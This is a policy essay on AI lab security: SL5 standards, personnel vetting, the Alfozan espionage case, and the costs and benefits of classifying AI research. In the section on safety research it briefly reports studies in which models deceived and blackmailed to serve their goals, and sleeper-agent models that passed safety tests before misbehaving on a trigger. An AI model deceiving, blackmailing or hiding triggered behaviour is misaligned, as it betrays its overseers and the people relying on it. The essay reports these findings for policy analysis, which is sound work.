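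Laboratories do not publish their security levels, as the talk *Security* points out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice does not reach SL5, but this does not show whether a particular company is at the second, third or fourth level. The break-ins of 2026 do not show this either, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that intruders reached its weights.

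In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that some measures could take years. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Hardware is one reason for the delay, since chipmakers have to design security features into a chip before manufacturing it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor for some protections, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for attackers who can physically tamper with a chip.

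The timetable may be too slow. SL5 would mainly protect a laboratory close to automating AI research, and the draft cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks laboratories will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if the current pace continues.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to speed this up. It would develop secure hardware, software and buildings and improve staff vetting, so that SL5 is available if the country decides it needs it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for a data centre that would run finished models at SL5, though its operators would have to accept limited connections and software they could not freely change.

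### Four ways to make companies comply

Competition discourages any one company from adopting expensive security alone. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied how other industries deal with this problem. They examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards, including those for nuclear, chemical and health care companies, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

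They found that such a system needs four things: a capable body to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps appeared. They also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the companies affected. For AI they set out four options and judged each one's effects:

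| Option | Who would have to comply | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by a new government institute | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for sales to the federal government | Developers that want federal business | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Nobody | Low | Low |

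Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become, and they do not recommend one option. The first option is the closest alternative to classification, though a company could still publish its methods. Congress would have to create it, and inspectors could visit sites, run their own attacks on a company's systems and suspend its operations if it failed.

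This option's "high" security rating is based on what a regulator could require, but no regulator can require SL5 until someone has worked out how to build it. The regulator could also name companies that fail to meet the standards, which could help spies choose a target. It would do better to wait until a company has fixed the weakness before naming it.

The fourth option is weak as a general policy, but it includes help that only the government can give. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving laboratories more intelligence about threats and more access to government personnel vetting.

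### How the government clears contractors

Defence contractors go through full government vetting to get a security clearance. A company cannot apply for one itself. A federal agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, because the company needs classified information for a particular job. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines who owns and controls the company, and certain senior managers must get personal clearances. If the company will keep classified material on its premises, the agency must also approve the site.

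Each employee who needs access fills in the SF-86, a form covering past addresses, jobs, finances, drug use, foreign relatives and travel. Investigators check the answers and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the results against 13 published guidelines. After granting the clearance, the government keeps checking criminal, financial and other records.

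Companies may request clearances only for people who need them for classified work. OpenAI and Google could therefore obtain clearances for engineers working on their Pentagon contracts, but they could not use those contracts to vet everyone who works on their next commercial model.

A 1995 executive order normally limits security clearances to US citizens. This is because the government wants evidence of loyalty to the United States, another government may have legal power over its own nationals, and American investigators often cannot check records or interview neighbours abroad. An agency can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to classified information for a specific contract, but not to Top Secret information or Restricted Data.

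The process is also slow. A Top Secret clearance took roughly eight months on average in early 2025, according to the agency's figures. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring outside AI experts into government quickly enough for a national security crisis. A law that suddenly required clearances at every laboratory would add thousands of applicants to the queue.

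### How many researchers a citizenship rule would affect

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many of their researchers are foreign citizens. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel cite a CSET estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States had been born or educated abroad. This is an upper bound on the share that a citizenship rule would exclude, since it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas. But losing even half that share of its researchers would seriously harm a laboratory.

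Denying a foreign researcher residency does not always make the research safer, because the researcher may continue it from a rented flat abroad, where secrets are harder to protect than in the lab's office. In April 2025 the US government denied a green card to Kai Chen, a Canadian at OpenAI who had worked on GPT-4.5 and had lived in the United States for 12 years. OpenAI thought a paperwork problem might have been the cause. According to The San Francisco Standard's *“One of the best AI researchers” was denied a Green Card* (2025), Chen moved to Vancouver, and a colleague said she was looking for an Airbnb to work from.

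### Vetting people according to their access

In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel proposed a system that does not depend on citizenship. It starts from the technology control plans that defence and chip companies have used for decades. These plans specify which foreign employees may see controlled technology and how the company will stop the others from seeing it. An AI laboratory would adapt the plan by recording employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, since a model can produce controlled information that was not in any file.

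The amount of vetting would depend on the harm an employee could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
- Employees who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would get the strictest review. The company would adapt the government's clearance guidelines, use a detailed questionnaire and keep vetting them after they started.

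The questions about contacts come from arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar someone from access. For certain transfers, a company instead checks whether the person regularly travels to particular countries, has business ties there or remains in contact with those countries' agents.

Some employees would still need an export licence. Each application covers one person and includes their CV, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Licence exceptions cover some technology for citizens of partner countries but not for Chinese citizens. The policy under the arms export rules is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens, and a laboratory cannot always predict whether a model's answer will fall under those rules. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep some employees out of weapons tests while letting them use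 the models for other work.

California law is another obstacle, because most of the leading laboratories have their headquarters there. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character must get the person's written permission, explain the investigation and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it concerns.

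National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from early June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure the most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." Khawam and Schnabel suggest that agencies keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. They would also let Congress override the California procedures for a few sensitive jobs.

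This would give companies the part of a clearance investigation that they cannot do themselves, without making their research secret. But it could be less fair to employees than the clearance process. Someone who is refused a clearance can generally get written reasons, as far as security allows, and the right to appeal. An engineer who lost access because of a confidential recommendation might get neither, so Congress should add a right to appeal if it changes the law.

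### The demand for tighter limits on foreigners

Alfozan's arrest strengthened calls for a tougher approach. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a group that wants democratic control of AI, warned that foreigners at AI companies could expose sensitive information. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information", she said, according to Mint. That is a good reason to vet people who know a company's plans as well as the few who handle its weights, but it does not show that foreigners are the right people to exclude.

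The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less militarised foreign policy, opposes excluding people by nationality. It argues that such exclusions would shrink American research and speed up China's efforts to do without the United States. It prefers specific safeguards in sensitive fields.

The evidence on whether foreigners are more likely to spy is limited. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the Defense Department looked at Americans who had spied between 1947 and 2015. Most were born in the United States, but those who began after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalised citizens or to have ties abroad. The study covers only Americans, so it does not show how often foreign staff spy. Of the cases in earlier sections, Klaus Fuchs and Linwei Ding were born abroad, while Theodore Hall and Jack Teixeira were Americans whom the government had approved for secret work.

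Even if foreigners were more likely to spy, nationality would be a poor way to identify spies. Suppose one in 1,000 foreign researchers was a spy, compared with one in 5,000 American researchers. A laboratory that excluded all foreigners would then lose 999 honest researchers for every spy it kept out, and it would still have American spies.

The best argument for treating some foreigners differently is that a government can put pressure on their relatives at home. Asking about family and contacts is a more direct test of this risk than checking citizenship, because a naturalised citizen may also have relatives in their country of origin, and a foreign citizen who left as a baby may have none there.

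### Three rules applied to Alfozan

Alfozan is accused of secretly recording meetings at OpenAI but has not been convicted. His lawyer said that "where someone was born is not evidence of anything", according to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026). KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that after his release on bond, prosecutors asked a judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. If the allegations are true, one question is which rules would have stopped him.

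The deemed-export rule would not have applied to the accused OpenAI staffer. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that he had been a permanent resident since 2020. Export law therefore did not count him as a foreign person, and OpenAI would not have needed a licence to show him controlled technology. A control plan limited to foreign persons would not have covered him either.

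A rule that only citizens could work at OpenAI would have excluded the Saudi engineer when he joined in July 2025. But American employers are generally not allowed to prefer citizens to permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that he had a naturalisation interview on 6 November 2026. If he had become a citizen that month, the rule would have allowed him to work there without any check of his contacts.

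Metz and Mekelburg report that he had travelled to Saudi Arabia 20 times in five years. Better vetting would have included questions about his travel. An investigator would probably have wanted to know more about the trips, although someone who grew up there has ordinary reasons to visit. The questions in the arms export rules might not have revealed them, because those questions concern countries under arms restrictions, and Saudi Arabia is not one of them. A laboratory would have to choose its own list of countries or, better, ask everyone in a sensitive job the same questions.

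Continuous monitoring had the best chance of working in the case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors say he used an AI tool for about a month, until 16 September, to ask about OpenAI's buildings, its meeting rooms and where its executives were, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*. They also point to his searches about Saudi officials and a folder he opened called "Saudi Gov Docs", according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Such searches would have been unusual for someone who worked on products, so a system that flagged them could have led someone to question him before the recorder was installed on about 28 September.

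This is easier to see with hindsight, because plenty of employees ask where a meeting room is, and reviewers would soon ignore a system that flagged all of them. Monitoring also would not have shown OpenAI his private WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family. Managers could use the same records to find employees who had complained to journalists or regulators about safety, so a company that monitors its staff closely should limit who can search the records and why.

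### China's limits on its own researchers

Chinese officials also worry that AI researchers will give away secrets, but they have reportedly responded by restricting the researchers' travel. At the end of February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The authorities had not imposed a complete ban, but people who went were to report their plans beforehand and, after returning, describe whom they had met.

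In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had gone further by restricting foreign travel for some employees, and that its parent company was holding some of their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, so it is unclear how many people the restrictions covered.

American clearance holders also have to report foreign travel, and the draft SL5 standard would require staff in sensitive jobs to give notice of it. An American company could not lawfully keep an employee's passport to stop her from leaving, and researchers with offers from several countries would be unlikely to join one that tried. China has this recruiting problem too. Khawam and Schnabel note that it is recruiting leading researchers from abroad, including some with no connection to China, and these researchers may hesitate to come if they expect trouble leaving.

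Chinese companies' habit of publishing their work also reduces what the travel limits can protect. DeepSeek has released its model weights and described many of its methods in public papers. Keeping an engineer at home may protect her company's plans and unpublished work, and it makes her harder for a foreign rival to hire, but it cannot protect methods the company has already published.

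## How AI research compares with nuclear and cryptographic secrets

Restricting researchers is worthwhile only if it keeps their work secret long enough to be useful. Earlier restrictions on nuclear physicists and cryptographers had very different results. The table compares nuclear research in the year of the first Atomic Energy Act, cryptography in the year of the secrecy orders against Davida and Nicolai, and frontier AI today.

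| | Nuclear research in 1946 | Cryptography in 1978 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | Government laboratories and their contractors | The NSA, with a few universities and companies | Private companies, mostly American and Chinese, and universities |
| What is already public | The basic physics and a general history of the bomb project | Public-key cryptography and a federal encryption standard | The basic methods and many complete models, but not the leading US companies' newest methods |
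| What else a rival needs | Uranium, and huge plants to make fissile material | An ordinary computer | Large numbers of advanced chips, electricity and data |
| Civilian use | Some medical isotopes, with power stations still years away | Banks starting to protect transfers | Very wide use by businesses and the public |
| Evidence of harm | Two destroyed cities | A possible loss of intelligence | Real cyberattacks, with larger dangers still in dispute |
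| How soon others find the same thing | Four years for the Soviet bomb, with help from spies | About four years for RSA, without spies | Often within a year, by various means |

A secrecy law has to bind the people who do the research. In 1946 most people who knew how to build a bomb had worked on the Manhattan Project and had already accepted secrecy. Today's AI researchers include employees of Chinese companies, whom an American statute cannot bind, and Americans who have promised secrecy only to an employer. In this respect a law for AI would be more like the NSA's attempt to restrain academics than like the Act of 1946.

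Much AI knowledge is public, as critics of classification often point out, but the same was true of nuclear physics. Mark and Scher note that scientists had freely discovered the foundations of the bomb over the preceding decades, and that building it then took infrastructure. The work a rival must do to turn public knowledge into a working product matters more than how much is public. A bomb took years of construction, while an encryption program took some programming. AI is in between, because anyone can download a capable model but few organisations have the chips to train one at the frontier.

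The evidence of harm also gives weaker support for AI secrecy than it may seem to. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. The group used its own software with a commercially available model, so keeping the research behind the model secret would not have stopped anyone from using it.

### How long earlier secrets lasted

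Secrecy explains only part of the four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bomb tests, because the Soviets spent much of that time building plants. Even Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until October 1952 because it first had to build reactors and a plutonium plant.

Cryptography doesn't require industrial plants, so its history is better evidence than nuclear history of how long an idea can stay secret. Britain's GCHQ developed an equivalent of RSA in 1973, and the MIT group found it independently only four years later. Differential cryptanalysis, which attacks a cipher by comparing how it encrypts pairs of similar messages, stayed secret much longer. Researchers at IBM knew about it by 1974 but kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, and it stayed out of the open literature until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990.

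IBM kept the attack secret for about 16 years, even though no born-secret law covered it. This was easier because few outsiders worked on ciphers in the 1970s and nobody could learn the attack just by using IBM's encryption.

Far more people could rediscover a secret in AI, and they can see from a released model what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies also built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, the first model of that kind, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

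Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares a laboratory's success to the first four-minute mile, because it shows other laboratories that the effort is worthwhile. A laboratory can avoid giving this hint only by keeping the model to itself, which means not selling it.

### Measuring the gap between AI companies

Most estimates of how quickly AI rivals catch up compare open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI uses an index that combines results from many tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government testing body, measured hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *How far behind are open models*, a post by the people who run the WeirdML coding benchmark, records when a closed model first reached each score on 17 benchmarks and when an open one first matched it.

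| Source | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
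| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The gap is probably larger on private tests because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on questions from public ones. But private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which sometimes make the models perform worse.

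AISI gives a range because the gap depended on the kind of task. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking exercises as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a long attack on a simulated company network, it only matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it used fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months, so the open models were catching up on its tests.

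### Why the gap does not measure secrecy

A four-month gap does not measure how long an AI secret lasts, because part of the delay is production time and would remain even if nothing were secret. Epoch AI points out that a company that fully understood a rival's model on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own.

Rivals can also get a model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. Epoch AI thinks such copying could reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

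Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain, and credits Chinese talent and resources. People also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* says American companies recruit each other's staff to learn their secrets, a slow and expensive way for knowledge to spread, while Chinese companies poach from each other in a more open market.

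Measuring from release dates can also understate how long a secret lasted. AI Frontiers reported that in August 2025 OpenAI had a model that could reach gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition but would not release it for months. A rival that matched the model four months after its release would have been much more than four months behind the original discovery.

The estimates also describe only gaps that open models have already closed, and the next gap may take longer to close. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but that a capable open reasoning model followed OpenAI's first one after only four months. AISI warns that its figures do not predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by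 a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, the best open model they had seen, far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws.

The most important limitation is that American companies already keep many of their methods secret. The measured gap therefore reflects that secrecy, along with copying, hiring, publication by other companies and independent discovery. Open models might fall further behind if American companies protected their insights better, but nobody knows by how much. If the gap comes mostly from a shortage of chips, better secrecy would add little to it.

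### The case for the nuclear analogy

Losing model weights is in one way more dangerous than losing a bomb design, because a stolen model is already a finished product. This is a good reason to guard the weights, but companies can do that even if the research that produced them isn't classified.

The best argument for keeping research itself secret is that a few insights may be very valuable. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Suppose an American company has ten times its rival's computing power and discovers a method that makes each chip ten times as productive. Its advantage grows to a hundredfold, but falls back to tenfold if the method leaks. If the rival alone had found the method, the two companies would be level.

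Mark and Scher compare chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. The comparison is useful because a rival needs both chips and algorithmic advances. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues recount in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. But chips are harder to control than plutonium, because people can smuggle them or rent them over the internet, and businesses everywhere have ordinary uses for them. Leaked insights can also weaken the chip controls, as Aschenbrenner's estimates implied, so secrecy is useful even if the controls are the main defence.

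However, chips also give the government an alternative to secrecy, because it can restrict their sale without deciding what researchers may say. Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that copying others' innovations probably would not make up for a tenfold shortage of it. If Epoch AI is right, export controls can preserve much of the American lead even when methods spread.

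### The case against it

A classification law could restrict new AI findings and leave textbooks public, so the weakest of the common objections is that universities everywhere teach the mathematics behind AI. That teaching does mean many people have the training to make the same findings, so an AI secret is likely to last less time than a cryptographic secret did when only a few outsiders worked on ciphers.

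Commerce is a bigger problem. AI companies pay for their research partly by selling access to the models it produces, and that access lets customers copy the models. The 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic complains about average fewer than 700 per account, a number an ordinary customer could easily reach. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens (pieces of text) from Claude. Researchers have used only about 4 billion tokens to copy DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model into smaller models.

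A company could stop much of this by offering its best models only to selected customers. But revenue from its other customers helps buy the chips, which seem to matter more than secrecy.

Secrecy is also less valuable because rivals are close behind. A competitor may match the results of a classified training method in less than a year, long before the default ten-year secrecy period ends and perhaps before an agency finishes writing its first secrecy rule.

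A short lead could still be worth protecting if AI begins to do most AI research. Companies with more computing power could then run more of the best models as researchers and pull further ahead, which Epoch AI expects may happen within a few years. Supporters and opponents of classification therefore disagree partly about timing. A few months of secrecy will achieve little if AI research continues at roughly its present speed, but could cover several generations of models if it accelerates sharply. In that case, a country could lose its lead if a rival obtained one method at the start.

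### Safety research and outside tests

Secrecy would also affect AI safety researchers. Much of what companies know about each other's failures comes from published research. AI Frontiers describes a study in which Anthropic tested 16 leading models and found that all of them engaged in deception, and even blackmail, when it served their goals. A 2024 study showed that a "sleeper agent" model could pass every safety test and then misbehave when given a particular trigger. Any developer could read these findings and check its own models for the same problems.

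Classified safety research could still circulate among people with clearances. Engineers at different companies might share more than they do now if the government protected their trade secrets and required them to exchange warnings. But most academics and many foreign researchers would lose access. AISI notes that open-weight models make it possible to do safety research that requires access to a model's weights. A law that ended the release of capable American open models would leave independent researchers with Chinese models or older American ones.

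Outside testers would face similar difficulties. RUSI argues that evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, while companies and governments have not agreed on how much is enough. European law lets the EU's AI Office request documents, evaluate general-purpose models and use independent experts. If the United States classified some of that information, an American company might be unable to comply with both American and European law.

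The Federation of American Scientists argues that people should demand verifiable evidence for AI's high-stakes outputs rather than accept them out of trust in an institution. If AI research were classified, cleared experts could still examine a model and publish a general conclusion, but other scientists could not repeat their tests.

### Whistleblowers and public oversight

Employees have been an important source of information about security and safety at AI companies, as the press reports on OpenAI showed. They can already be fired or sued for telling a journalist company secrets, and they could go to prison if the information were classified.

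On a classified project, employees can lawfully report wrongdoing to an inspector general and, in some circumstances, to Congress's intelligence committees. Agencies may not revoke a clearance in retaliation, but an employee might find retaliation difficult to prove because courts are very reluctant to review the reasons for clearance decisions. Reporting is safer for employees when the research is a trade secret instead, because a 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. That protection may not cover reports of dangerous AI testing, since such testing may be legal.

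Classifying AI research could improve oversight if it came with a duty to show officials the models inside private laboratories. AI Frontiers says policymakers are "flying blind" about those models. The Pentagon already stations its own staff in weapons contractors' factories, as *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* points out. But Congress can require inspections without classifying the research, and the former OpenAI board member who testified for CSET saw no necessary conflict between protecting companies' secrets and monitoring their work.

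Voters would be worse off under classification, because they can now read company reports on many models, however incomplete, and hear researchers dispute them.

### Agreements between governments

Countries may want to share safety methods even with rivals, because an accident in one country can harm the others. Nuclear secrecy has sometimes made this difficult. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered giving Pakistan permissive action links, which prevent a warhead from being detonated without a code, but decided that legal restrictions ruled it out. Pakistani officials also worried that American devices might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

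AI companies could face similar uncertainty. Conner considers it an open question whether the unpublished federal framework for frontier models stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company may not know whether it can let an ally's safety institute test a model before release.

Governments can verify some agreements without exposing their secrets. From 1996, American, Russian and international experts worked on instruments that would measure a sealed container and show only whether its contents met an agreed description of weapons material, so that inspectors would not learn the warhead's design. A similar system for AI might confirm that a data centre had not exceeded an agreed limit on training without revealing the training method. But the inspected country would have to disclose where its chips were, so it could not keep the data centre's existence secret.

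### The risks of publishing

Publishing capability research carries risks too. A paper that halves the cost of training a model helps careless developers as much as careful ones. Safety researchers can also speed up AI development by accident. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used the technique to make ChatGPT, which greatly intensified commercial competition.

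AI can also make older forms of openness more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. GLM-5.3, an open model, turned the fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Publishing fixes before delivering them is a normal practice that lets other programmers inspect the work, but an attacker could now exploit the delay cheaply.

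When developers repair a software flaw, they need secrecy only until users have received the update, and permanent secrecy would stop others from checking the repair. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards could also warn the developer before publishing. Advance warning works less well for a cheaper training method, because no update can make the method harmless. Its discoverer has to weigh the benefits of publication to science and smaller companies against the help it would give a dangerous project, usually without knowing whether that project is already close to finding the same method.
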